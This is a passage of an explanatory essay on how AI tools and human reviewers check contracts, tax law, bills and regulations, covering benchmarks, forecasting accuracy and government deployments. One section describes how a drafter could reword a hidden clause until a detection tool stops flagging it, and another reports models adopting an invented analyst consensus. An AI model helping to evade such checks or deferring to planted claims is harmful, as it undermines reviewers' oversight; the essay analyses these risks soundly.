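In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI can find such clauses. They had one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, plant almost 24,000 flaws in about 7,500 versions of real contracts. Some flaws made a contract contradict itself, for example by defining a term in two incompatible ways. Others made it conflict with a law. One of their illustrations changes a clause saying that a company "shall provide" accommodations for disabled employees so that it provides them "as deemed appropriate", although US law makes them mandatory.

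A second model discarded weak flaws. Three language-technology researchers then reviewed a sample and accepted 98.58% of it. One legal expert had confirmed that the categories of flaw were realistic, but lawyers don't appear to have checked the individual flaws.

In the simplest task, four models had to say only whether a contract contained any discrepancy. The researchers published each model's accuracy, recall (the share of altered contracts it flagged) and precision (the share of the contracts it flagged that had been altered). Together, these numbers imply how often each model flagged unaltered contracts.

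Take Gemini 2.5 Flash and the flaws that consist of leaving out something the law requires. The published figures imply that about 497 of every 1,000 contracts in this test were altered. The model flagged 92.1% of those, or about 457. Since only 48.8% of its flags were correct, it must have raised about 937 in total, which leaves 480 for the 503 unaltered contracts. The same calculation for all four models gives:

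| Model | Altered contracts flagged | Unaltered contracts flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | about 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75% | about 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | about 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | about 88% |

None of the four models could usefully tell an altered contract from an original. A detection rate of 92% is misleading without the last column. Gemini 2.5 Flash would have been slightly more accurate if it had answered "yes" every time.

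The test accounts for part of this result, though. Real contracts contain vague terms and contradictions of their own, so a model that reports a flaw in an unaltered contract may be right. In a harder round, the models had to point to the flaw and explain it, which is more useful to a reviewer. AI judges gave the explanations about 4 out of 5 for clarity but only around 2 for completeness. Showing the models one worked example made them miss fewer flaws but raise more false alarms. When the flaw broke a law, even the best model named the right law less than 14% of the time. If a model flags a clause for the wrong reason, the reviewer still has to work out what the clause does.

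All four models are at least a generation old, and newer ones are probably much better. In the citation tests by Liu and colleagues, most of the passages that Claude Opus 4.8 flagged contained an error. But that model could check a brief against the cases it cited, and a planted clause often has no such source. Roy Choudhury and colleagues also tested each flaw in isolation and left interacting flaws for future work, so their results don't show whether AI can find a provision that arises only from a combination of clauses.

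### Searching tax law for loopholes

Tax law is a natural place to test for combinations because many avoidance schemes combine steps that are each lawful. In 2022 Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme proposed an AI system called Shelter Check to find such schemes before tax advisers do. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023) explains that they wanted Congress, the courts, academics and the tax authority to be able to use it.

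*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) tests OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 on schemes that taxpayers had used. The models judged whether a scheme worked, then judged a version with an extra step that should have made it fail. The second test exposes a model that approves everything. In other tasks, the models had to supply one missing step or build a whole scheme from the background, the goal and the relevant legal authorities.

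No model consistently produced tax schemes that worked. An earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, produced one that appears to be workable and new, and the researchers believe it was the first tax strategy a language model had invented.

A search that mostly fails can still be useful, because one working example is enough to prove that a loophole exists. Suppose a model proposes 100 tax schemes, one of them works, and a specialist needs two hours to assess each. The tax authority would find a real loophole after 200 hours of work, but it would learn very little about how many remained. A tax adviser could run the same search and profit from a single loophole, while the authority would have to find and close every one that mattered.

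The prototype in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) is more systematic. It runs scenarios through a formal, machine-readable version of tax rules and looks for outcomes that reveal avoidance. It can't invent a rule halfway through an argument, as a language model might. But it can search only the rules that somebody has formalised, and if the formal version misstates the law, it may report a loophole that doesn't exist or miss a real one. The prototype's developers expect that adding rules and scenarios could expose schemes that are still unknown.

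### Fifty false alarms for one hidden clause

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when hidden clauses are rare. Suppose a tool flags 90% of planted clauses and 5% of harmless ones. In a bill with 1,000 clauses, one of them planted, it will flag about 50 harmless clauses and have a 90% chance of flagging the planted one. If only one bill in 20 contains a planted clause, a reviewer will go through about 1,100 false flags for each planted clause she finds.

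The list still saves her a great deal of time. If she needs six minutes to examine a clause properly, all 1,000 would take her 100 hours and the 51 flagged ones about five. But there is a 10% chance that the planted clause isn't on the list. She also has to examine the fiftieth flagged clause as carefully as the first, which she may not do after 40 false alarms in a row.

Running a second tool on the flagged clauses could shorten the list. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, two or three false flags would remain, but the chance of catching the planted clause would fall from 90% to 81%. Two language models trained on similar text would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second would remove fewer false flags.

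False alarms are a far worse problem when the tool looks for clauses that do harm in combination. The same 1,000 clauses form 499,500 pairs, so a 5% false-alarm rate on pairs would produce almost 25,000 false flags. Keeping the number near 50 would require a rate of about one in 10,000. It helps to limit the search to linked clauses and to require the tool to describe a scenario in which the pair does harm. The reviewer can then dismiss absurd scenarios in seconds, though she may need an hour to check a plausible one.

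### Whether the same tools help a drafter hide a clause

Someone who wants to hide a provision could test it on a detection tool and reword it until the tool stops flagging it. If each new wording had an independent 10% chance of getting past the tool, this would take ten attempts on average, and with AI each attempt takes seconds. The 90% detection rate in the example therefore applies only when drafters can't test their text on the reviewer's tool beforehand. Because of this risk, Roy Choudhury and colleagues share their altered contracts only with people who apply for access and state their purpose, and they prohibit using the data to train models to evade detection.

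The drafter's advantage has limits. Reviewers can use a different tool or ask questions the drafter didn't anticipate. A hidden clause must also have an effect, which usually requires a court or an official to read it later and agree on what it does. Sampson could propose using the 2006 clause only because its meaning was clear to anyone who compared it with the old law. If a clause is so obscure that no reviewer can follow it, a judge may not give it the meaning the drafter wanted.

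Honest drafters can use the same tools to find their own mistakes before a vote. A search for categories that the 2017 tax act created but left out of the relevant lists might have caught the missing 15-year life, an omission its drafters would have wanted to know about.

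## Checking what a policy will do

A checker can understand the whole text of a bill and still not know what it will do. The Rebuild America's Schools Act of 2019 would have told the US Department of Education to study the physical condition of every public school, but left the method to the department. The department could have compiled existing records and sampled some schools, or sent inspectors to many of them. The cost depended largely on that choice. The Congressional Budget Office, the nonpartisan agency that estimates what bills will cost, says it had to ask experts which method the department would probably pick.

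A lawyer can check whether a rule is legal using statutes and decisions that already exist, but evidence about the rule's effects may take years to appear, and some never will. Measuring those effects means comparing what happened under the rule with what would have happened without it. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) points out that even an estimate made years later is therefore partly hypothetical. For example, when Congress ordered cuts in sulphur dioxide pollution in 1990, analysts did not foresee that about two million tons of reductions would have happened anyway because of railroad deregulation and other changes. Crediting those tons to the law would overstate what it achieved.

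### Checking the reasons and checking the forecast

A checker can test the reasons behind a forecast long before the outcome is known. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking an AI system from the startup FutureSearch how likely it was that the US rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The system answered 7% after five minutes. A reader can already look up two of its reasons, that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that a 2025 trial of germicidal ultraviolet light found no significant reduction in infections.

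She can't check the 7% forecast until 2040, and even then she will learn little from one outcome, because it takes many forecasts to tell a good forecaster from a mediocre one. If infections haven't halved, a forecaster who said 20% will look right too. That result is only 1.16 times as likely under a 7% chance as under a 20% chance (0.93 ÷ 0.80).

Sensible reasons can also lead to a bad forecast. In 2003 CBO projected that Medicare Part D, a new prescription drug benefit, would cost $552 billion through 2013. Drug spending had been growing faster than its long-term trend, and the analysts assumed this would continue for most of the decade. *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections* (Elmendorf 2013) put the cost at $358 billion, about 35% less. Patents had expired on many drugs, few new brand-name drugs had appeared, and fewer people had enrolled than expected. A checker in 2003 could have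 confirmed the recent growth and questioned whether it would continue, but she couldn't have proved the assumption wrong.

A forecast can come out right for the wrong reasons as well. This example adapts one from Harrington and colleagues:

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Plants affected | 100 | 200 |
| Cost per plant | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Total cost | $20 million | $20 million |
| Units of pollution removed | 7,500 | 5,000 |
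| Cost per unit removed | $2,667 | $4,000 |

The forecast of total cost was exactly right, so an auditor who compared only the predicted and actual cost would have found nothing wrong. But if each unit removed is worth $3,000 to the public, the agency got benefits of $15 million and a net loss of $5 million, instead of the $22.5 million in benefits and $2.5 million net gain it expected.

### The checks that governments already run

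US agencies must prepare an economic analysis for every major rule, which in 1999 meant one expected to cost more than $100 million a year. The analysts go through roughly these steps:

1. They project a baseline, meaning what would happen without the rule, such as how many plants would operate and how much each would pollute.
2. They predict how firms will comply and how much pollution that will remove.
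3. They estimate the costs and, where they can, put a money value on the benefits.
4. They do the same for the main alternatives.

OIRA and the public can then challenge any step. The analyses that Harrington and colleagues studied routinely counted equipment and running costs, rarely counted the government's monitoring and enforcement costs, and left out discouraged investment. An estimate could therefore be accurate for the costs it counted and still miss others.

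The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 requires an estimate of a bill's budget effects at certain points in the legislative process, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). CBO starts from a baseline, which projects revenue and spending if current laws stay in force. Its analysts then work out how agencies would carry out the bill and how people would respond. The resulting change to the budget is the bill's "score." The staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimate changes in tax revenue. A score covers only the government's money, so a bill can have an accurate score and still fail to do what its sponsor wanted.

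Estimating a bill's cost is one of the few checks that Congress nearly always completes before a vote. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) finishes an estimate before almost all floor votes, according to Swagel's *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations*, although members sometimes amend a bill after the estimate is finished. CBO had a staff of 274 as of March 2026, which Swagel expected to fall to about 268.

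Policies are reviewed much less consistently after they take effect. CBO compares its projections with the results every year, but Elmendorf wrote that it is often "difficult or impossible to determine, even in retrospect" what one law did to the budget. The money involved may be a small part of a large account, and most of the bills that CBO scores never become law. When Harrington and colleagues studied agencies that write rules, the agencies had neither a legal duty nor much incentive to review their rules afterward.

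A bill in Congress, H.R. 2666, would require the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to publish follow-ups on major laws and explain any gap of more than 10% between its estimates and the actual results, according to the National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *New Legislation Seeks Greater Accountability for CBO's Estimates*. For many laws, CBO would have no reliable way to measure that gap.

### How accurate past estimates have been

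#### Rules

Agencies tend to overestimate what their rules will cost. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington and colleagues, 2000) compares agencies' forecasts for 28 rules, mostly US environmental and workplace safety rules, with later assessments. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three. In the paper's 1999 draft, a forecast counted as accurate if the later figure fell within the forecast's stated error range or within 25% of the forecast.

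Agencies were better at forecasting the cost of removing each unit of pollution than the total cost. For federal environmental and workplace rules, the per-unit forecasts were often accurate, and the inaccurate ones were too low about as often as too high. Forecasts of total cost were too high largely because the rules removed less pollution than expected, so the agencies probably overestimated the benefits too. For example, industry spent far less than forecast on a 1976 standard for coke ovens, mainly because compliance was incomplete.

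Some savings were real. One decision on how much of a toxic chemical to allow in cattle was based on the assumption that a strict limit would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals. After the limit took effect, farmers adapted and had to destroy three. Such innovation is hard for a checker to predict, because she would have to think of the solution before the people with the most reason to look for it.

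The sample isn't representative, because it includes only rules whose results somebody had studied in detail. Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 draft used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, but few rules overall do. Agencies overestimated the costs of at least seven of those eight, so the sample may exaggerate agencies' general tendency to overestimate.

Forecasts of benefits have been no more reliable. Resources for the Future, the research group where Harrington and colleagues worked, later ran 34 retrospective reviews of environmental rules. Of 22 benefit estimates, ten were at least 25% too high, six were about right and six were too low, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

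#### Bills

Elmendorf lists the laws for which CBO could match an estimate to a result:

| Law or programme | CBO's estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Part D, through 2013 | $552 billion cost | 35% lower |
| 2009 Recovery Act spending, through 2012 | $519 billion cost | 7% higher |
| Emergency unemployment benefits, 2008–12 | $199 billion cost | 5% higher |
| Radio spectrum auctions under a 1997 law | $25 billion raised | About a third lower |
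| Radio spectrum auctions under a 2005 law | $25 billion raised | About 30% higher |

Emergency spending over five years came close to CBO's estimates, while revenue from the auctions depended on what wireless companies would bid years later. CBO chose these examples to illustrate its own record, though they include large misses.

Outside critics have found worse errors in Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation, which campaigns for lower taxes, reports that CBO put the cost of the 2022 clean vehicle tax credits at about $14 billion over a decade and that later estimates ran from about $200 billion to about $400 billion. Part of the increase came from a Treasury decision about leased cars, which no reader could have found in the bill's text. Congress has since repealed the electric vehicle credit, so nobody will observe its full ten-year cost.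 CBO has also erred in the other direction, substantially underestimating the savings from three major health reforms, according to a study published by the Commonwealth Fund, a health policy foundation.

CBO's record on the whole budget is better documented, but it is little help in judging estimates for single bills. For fiscal year 2025, the June 2024 projections were 6% too low for revenue and 2% too low for spending, close to the long-run average errors of 6% and 3%, according to CBO (2026). About a third of the revenue error came from customs duties, because the government raised tariffs and CBO doesn't try to predict such decisions. In fiscal year 2023, the deficit exceeded the projection by 3.9% of GDP, which CBO calls unusually large.

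A 6% error in 2025 revenue is about $300 billion. If a bill reduced tax revenue by $10 billion a year, that would be about 3% of the usual error, and nobody could detect it by looking at total revenue. Errors also grow the further ahead CBO projects. CBO has overestimated revenue by an average of 1.2% in the first full fiscal year after a projection and 5.6% in the sixth, according to its *Accuracy of Projections*.

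### AI forecasters and policy questions

On 5 September 2026 an AI system became the first to win the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. A forecast from human superforecasters, people with outstanding records, can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars for one and takes ten minutes.

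AI systems may now match superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several are statistically indistinguishable from them on the institute's benchmark. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing AI systems with human forecasts that haven't been updated. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

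A forum post by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) raises a problem that matters more for policy. On some benchmark questions, forecasters receive the current prediction-market price. Dominus calculates that 442 forecasters did worse than that price and that none reliably beat it. A forecaster predicting the effects of clause 40 of a bill usually has no market price to start from.

#### From tournament questions to policy effects

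One question in the Metaculus Cup was whether any US state or EU country would restrict data-centre development. It had a clear answer within four months. A question about how such a restriction would affect electricity prices is different because it is conditional on a restriction being adopted, it is about cause and effect, and its answer may take years.

About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Experts at the institute expect steady improvement but think AI still trails the best human forecasters on these questions.

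A correct conditional forecast can also mislead a legislator. The answer to "If Congress passes a stimulus bill, will unemployment be high next year?" is probably yes, because Congress passes stimulus bills in recessions. That doesn't mean the bill causes unemployment. An AI system can try to separate the bill's effect from the recession's by making forecasts for many combinations of background conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team to forecast. At least one company does something similar, but no study has measured how well it works.

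Computer games offer one way to test causal forecasts, because a researcher can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) describes early trials with two changes, a new form of government and an extra 500 gold in the treasury. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts became much worse when it had to account for the new government, but stayed about as accurate when the question included an "if" that changed nothing. The model apparently handled the conditional wording but misjudged the effects of the new government. The researchers don't present these trials as a finished benchmark.

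Researchers could test a policy repeatedly on a simulated population, with AI models playing taxpayers or patients. Anyone checking the policy this way would need evidence that the simulated people respond to a tax or a ban as real people do, and a more detailed simulation can't provide that by itself.

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested whether four models could judge the direction of 40 real policy effects that researchers had already measured, such as whether fining parents for collecting their children late from daycare increased lateness (it did). The models were right 79.6% of the time. On the 26 cases where they had to choose between "increase", "decrease" and "no significant change", they were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

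The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 96.3% overall. But the benchmark used prominent studies that were probably in the models' training data, so the scores may overstate how well the models would do on a new policy. The benchmark also tested only the direction of each effect, and a finance ministry needs to know the size. Asking each question ten times and taking the majority answer raised overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, because the models tended to repeat the same mistakes.

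Developers can improve an AI forecaster by scoring it on hundreds of short-term questions. They can't easily do this for the effects of laws, because often nobody knows what those effects were, even afterwards. Wei's verifier's law suggests that AI should improve more slowly at predicting what a bill will do than at winning forecasting tournaments. AI forecasts can still help a checker with questions about a policy that will be answered soon, such as whether an agency will meet its first deadline or how many firms will apply for a grant.

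### Whether the drafter knows more than the checker

A drafter can't predict a rule's effects any better than a checker can. If estimating those effects takes a drafter 40 hours of expert work, it takes a checker about as long, so checking is neither easier nor harder than drafting. Agencies' past cost estimates give this view some support. Agencies overestimated the costs of their own rules, which made those rules harder to defend. Harrington and colleagues take this as evidence against the theory that agencies understate costs to expand their own role.

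The proposer and the checker of a policy are less evenly matched when one has better data. Regulated firms usually know their own costs better than the agency. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) used to receive income data on student borrowers from the Education Department, but in 2024 the department began taking some of that data from the IRS, and CBO has no legal right to see tax data for this purpose. CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, said the change would significantly weaken its analysis of student aid starting in spring 2026.

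A drafter can also gain an advantage without knowing more than the checker. She needs only one plausible forecast that favours her policy, while the checker has to judge which of many plausible forecasts to believe. Suppose a rule would lose $50 million a year on the best estimate, but reasonable choices about the baseline, compliance and new technology make the result vary with a standard deviation of $100 million. If the results follow a bell curve, about 31% of reasonable analyses will show a gain. A drafter who runs ten independent analyses has a 97.5% chance of getting at least one that shows a gain (1 − 0.69¹⁰). If she publishes the best of the ten, it will on average show a gain of about $104 million.

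Every assumption in the published analysis may survive scrutiny, because the bias comes from choosing that analysis over others. The person who chose it may not have intended the bias. Harrington and colleagues describe a similar effect in public construction, known as the winner's curse. Planners who choose the cheapest-looking option for each part of a project tend to pick the ones whose costs they have underestimated, so the whole project costs more than they expected.

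AI makes the ten analyses easy for both sides to run. A checker with access to the same data can run her own and see that most of them show a loss, but she has to vary the assumptions herself. If she gives a model the drafter's whole package and asks for a verdict, the model may repeat the drafter's conclusion. When Yanjie He added an invented "analyst consensus" that a policy had no effect, the models' accuracy fell from 80.8% to 57.1%.

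How far a drafter can bias a forecast depends on who would lose if it were wrong. Robert Moses, who ran New York's public works for decades, is said to have deliberately underestimated costs to win quick approval, then asked for more money once construction had started and legislators were committed. Harrington and colleagues suggest that such underestimates are less likely for regulations, because an agency and its contractors both want a project to go ahead, while firms facing a new rule usually don't want it and complain loudly if the agency underestimates their costs.

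### Trying a policy before committing to it

A government that can't check a forecast of a policy's effects can sometimes gather evidence by trying the policy. In a pilot, it introduces the policy in a few places and compares them with similar places without it. The comparison helps estimate what would have happened without the policy, especially if the government chooses the places at random. With a sunset clause, the policy starts everywhere but expires on a set date unless legislators renew it.

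A hypothetical policy that matters for ten years has a 60% chance of working, which would gain $100 million a year, and a 40% chance of failing, which would lose $120 million a year. Its expected gain is $12 million a year. The figures below assume that the pilot identifies a failure correctly and is too small to bring much gain or loss itself, and that no review rejects a policy that works.

| Approach | Expected gain over ten years |
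|---|---|
| Adopt the policy permanently | $120 million |
| Three-year sunset, and the review spots every failure | $456 million |
| Three-year sunset, and the review spots half of failures | $288 million |
| Three-year sunset, and legislators always renew | $120 million |
| Three-year pilot, then adopt only if it worked | $420 million, minus the cost of the pilot |

The sunset clause does slightly better than a pilot if the review is perfect, because the country gets three years of the policy's expected gain while it waits for the results. But a policy that applies everywhere leaves no comparison group, so its review will probably miss more failures than a pilot would. The clause adds no value if legislators renew the policy out of habit.

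Congress set a series of expiry dates for the emergency unemployment benefits it introduced in 2008, and passed 12 laws to create, expand and extend them. The Congressional Budget Office made a new estimate for each law, and its total through 2012 was within 5% of the actual cost. Its ten-year estimate for Medicare Part D was off by 35%. Shorter horizons probably explain some of the difference, although the cost of unemployment benefits may simply be easier to predict. The accuracy of the cost estimates doesn't show whether the benefits helped people find work.

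A trial can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. A factory owner may not buy expensive equipment to comply with a rule that could lapse in three years, and a short pilot may end before anyone invents a cheaper way to comply. Pilots can also miss effects that appear only at full scale. A training scheme for 500 people may get most of them jobs, but 500,000 graduates of the same scheme would compete with each other for vacancies. Neither a pilot nor a sunset clause offers much protection when the first use of a policy is hard to reverse.

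## How well people and AI tools catch errors in official documents

The best-measured uses of AI review in government are searches for every passage of a certain type in more text than anyone can read. Researchers can measure how well an AI tool does this because the question it answers about each passage is definite. For example, a person who reads an old property deed can usually tell within a minute whether it bars buyers of a certain race.

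### Racial covenants in 5.2 million pages

In 2021 California ordered its counties to find and strike out racial covenants, clauses in deeds that barred people of particular races from buying or occupying a property. The Supreme Court made them unenforceable in 1948, but they remain in the records. Santa Clara County's deeds from before 1980 fill 5.2 million pages. At a minute a page, reading them would take 86,667 hours and cost about $1.4 million at the minimum wage.

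*AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (Surani, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) describes training a small open language model to do the search. Running it on the whole collection took six days and cost $258. Converting the scans to text took another 215 hours of computing, and people had to label 3,801 pages beforehand.

On 739 labelled pages kept out of the training data, the model found 99.4% of the covenants and flagged no clean pages. A keyword search found 97.1% of the covenants but also flagged 28.9% of the clean pages. At that rate, the search would produce about 1.5 million false flags across the collection, although the clean pages in the test were probably harder to classify than most.

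The full run was a tougher test because covenants were much rarer. Fewer than two in 1,000 deeds in the collection contained one, compared with about 70% of the test pages. The model also mistakenly flagged "fair housing" clauses from the 1970s, which forbid discrimination, because its training data contained nothing like them. After the researchers discarded low-confidence flags, they checked a random 200 of the rest and found two false ones. County lawyers must still approve every redaction, and they had already confirmed more than 4,500 of the roughly 7,500 covenants.

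Missed covenants are harder to measure. The researchers had found many of their labelled pages by searching for racial terms, so the test probably under-represented covenants with unusual wording. Reading unflagged pages at random would reveal little. If the model missed 5% of covenants, about 400 would remain, or one in every 13,000 pages, and a reader would need about 220 hours to find each one.

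### San Francisco's commissions and reports

A related Stanford project built the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), which looks for every provision of a given type in a legal code. It splits the code into passages of about 1,000 words and attaches to each one the headings, definitions and cross-references it depends on. A language model then decides whether each passage fits a written description of that type of provision.

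*What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which the AI tool STARA listed San Francisco's commissions and advisory bodies, which the city had been unable to count. STARA searched the municipal code and 15,833 resolutions in 20 minutes for $0.86. It found all 111 bodies on the city's list that fitted the definition, plus 33 more. In a hand-checked sample of 50 results, 94% were correct.

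Two city employees searched part of the code for comparison. In about two hours, one found 21 of the 35 known bodies (60%) and the other found 30 (86%). They found between one and eight of the 24 possible bodies that the city's list had missed. Two people are a very small sample, but both missed known bodies even though they knew what they were looking for. The researchers estimated from the employees' pace that the whole job would take one person 8 to 13.5 hours and cost about $3,000.

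STARA did less well on a harder task. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested STARA and two commercial tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance laws. They took the correct answers from a compilation that teams of Labor Department attorneys spend more than six months preparing. STARA agreed with the attorneys on 83% of the questions, Lexis+ AI on 64% and Westlaw's tool on 58%, compared with 50% for answering "yes" every time.

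Many of STARA's apparent mistakes were actually the attorneys' omissions. For example, the attorneys listed ten states that allow, or have laws authorising, unemployment benefits for people starting a business. STARA missed one of the ten but found five that the attorneys had left out. Correcting the attorneys' errors raised STARA's score to 92%.

The 92% figure may be too high. Afane and colleagues, who include some of STARA's developers, concentrated their corrections on questions where STARA disagreed with the attorneys. If both had made the same mistake, STARA's answer still counted as correct. The figure also isn't comparable with the commercial tools' scores, which the researchers didn't correct in the same way.

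San Francisco then used STARA to find every report that its laws require departments to write. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025) says STARA found 528, of which the city could amend 488 by ordinary legislation. City lawyers asked departments which ones they still needed, then proposed deleting 140 and changing 34. One was a biennial report on newspaper racks that the city had already removed. The announcement gives no error rate for this search.

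The resulting ordinance ran to 362 pages, and city supervisors struggled to check it. The board's clerk, Angela Calvillo, said that the official summary left out some changes and that she and a colleague had trouble working out what other changes did, Mission Local (2026) reported. One supervisor, Myrna Melgar, used Claude to understand the text. The board postponed its vote from 30 June 2026 to 14 July.

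During those two weeks, supervisors restored several reporting requirements, including one that the police share domestic violence data. The ordinance then passed 7–4. It reduced the city's audits of its surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years, despite two supervisors' objections, according to Mission Local.

STARA could find the requirement to write a surveillance audit, but how often the city needs one is a policy choice. The search made it practical to propose well over a hundred such choices in a single text, and the supervisors still had to judge each one. City lawyers and departments had reviewed the list a year earlier, but two more weeks of scrutiny led to changes.

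### Sorting 50,000 consultation responses

The UK government's Consult tool had a less definite task, because people can reasonably disagree about a comment's theme. The run described earlier, on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry, cost £240. Outside consultants can charge up to £100,000 and take months to analyse one consultation, according to the government's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. The experts spent 22 hours checking, which is less than 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have read them all.

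The UK government tested the AI tool Consult by comparing its labels with those people gave the same responses. *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82. An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a tool finds most of the right labels and adds few wrong ones. Human reviewers scored 0.74 when compared with each other.

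In a second comparison, the journalist Elizabeth Greenberg reports that Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds because matching either group counted as agreement, so a tool that copied one group's answers would have scored 100%.

If agreeing means choosing identical labels, Consult can have matched both groups only where the groups matched each other, which was at most 55% of the time. Since Consult matched at least one group 83% of the time, its average agreement with a single group was somewhere between 42%, if it never matched both at once, and 69%, or (83 + 55) ÷ 2. The F1 scores are better evidence that Consult sorts about as consistently as a person does.

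Consistent sorting is probably enough to estimate how many people raised a common complaint. It is less reassuring if the most important response is one engineer's warning that a proposal won't work, because Consult could misfile that response without any visible effect on its scores.

### Veterans' contracts and bill summaries

In 2025 a DOGE engineer used AI to decide which Department of Veterans Affairs contracts the government could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and found that it gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or roughly 2,500 words. The model estimated that more than 1,000 contracts were worth $34 million each, although some were worth only $35,000.

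The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning that the department could do without them. That judgment depends on what the department's own staff can do and what patients need, and a contract's opening pages seldom contain this information. Nobody has published the share of these flags that were wrong, or tested the tool on contracts that specialists had already judged. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts.

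The Congressional Research Service, which writes nonpartisan analysis for Congress, tested AI-written bill summaries against a standard for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee on 25 June 2026 that less than 3% had met it, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026). The service had tried six models on about 1,000 bills over two years. Legis1 reports 3,000 summaries, which is plausible if several models summarised the same bills.

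The result is hard to interpret. Neither FedScoop nor the Committee on House Administration names the models in its account of the hearing, and any models tested two years ago are now far behind the best. The 3% is also a pass rate, so a summary with one misleading phrase may count as a failure, just as a useless one would. Neither account includes a pass rate for the analysts' own first drafts. Donfried was also asking for $1.6 million a year for better models and staff to work on them.

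Even so, if almost every summary needs correcting, an analyst has to read the bill anyway. The service now plans to use AI for individual steps of the work, such as identifying which bills are about to reach the floor so that analysts can summarise those first. That task is narrower, and staff can soon see whether the tool was right.

### Why searches save so much time

The deed and commission searches had a written definition of what counted, a fixed set of documents and a sample of results that people could score. The contract tool had just the fixed set, and it used only part of each document. Consult had all three, but its scores measure agreement with people who often disagreed with each other.

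Searches also save time because people have to check only what the tool flags. If reading an item takes *r* minutes, confirming a flagged one takes *v* minutes, and the tool flags a fraction *f* of all items, people spend an average of *fv* minutes per item instead of *r*. The tool therefore reduces human time by a factor of *r*/(*fv*).

Santa Clara's model flagged about 0.14% of pages. If confirming a flagged page takes as long as reading any other, checking only those pages cuts reading time almost 700-fold. San Francisco may have saved much less time, and the greater benefit there was a more complete list. Spending three minutes on each of STARA's roughly 145 results would take more than seven hours, slightly less than the low estimate of eight hours for doing the whole job by hand.

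An analyst has to compare every bill summary with its bill, so *f* is 1 for summaries. If experts checked every label Consult assigned, *f* would be 1 there too, and the tool would save little time. Consult saves time because the government accepts most of its labels without checking them, which is reasonable only if the tool is as accurate on the responses nobody read as it was in tests.

One discovery can justify using a tool whose error rate is unknown, as with the loophole searches in tax law. In Estonia, an AI error-finder built by a member of the public flagged a fault in gambling legislation that let online casinos avoid tax. The fault was costing the government about €2 million a month, according to Stokel-Walker.

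### How often people catch errors

Most plans for using AI in government depend on people to correct its mistakes, but Williams found no body of evidence on how often reviewers catch these mistakes in legal work. Some organisations instead track the share of drafts that reviewers accept unchanged. A high share may mean that the tool is good or that the reviewers are lenient.

Experiments with planted errors in other fields suggest that careful readers miss many of them. Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, sent medical reviewers papers with nine major errors each. The reviewers reported fewer than three on average. Some may have noticed more but stopped listing errors once they had enough to reject the paper.

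Adding readers helps less than it would if each person's misses were independent. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Raymond Panko reported that students working alone found 63% of the errors planted in a spreadsheet, and groups of three found 83%. With independent misses, three people would find about 95% (1 − 0.37³). The shortfall suggests that some errors are hard for everyone to see.

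#### Rare errors and hurried reviews

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in 100 did. They also stopped searching sooner when tools were rare.

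The effect may not carry over from scanning pictures to reading regulations, but if it does, better AI drafts will make reviewers worse at finding the errors that remain. The reviewed drafts could still contain fewer errors overall. Suppose 100 drafts contain 50 errors and reviewers miss 7% of them, which leaves 3.5 on average. If a better model makes one error in 100 drafts and reviewers miss 30%, 0.3 remain on average. The higher miss rate is more dangerous when the remaining error is deliberate or unusually harmful.

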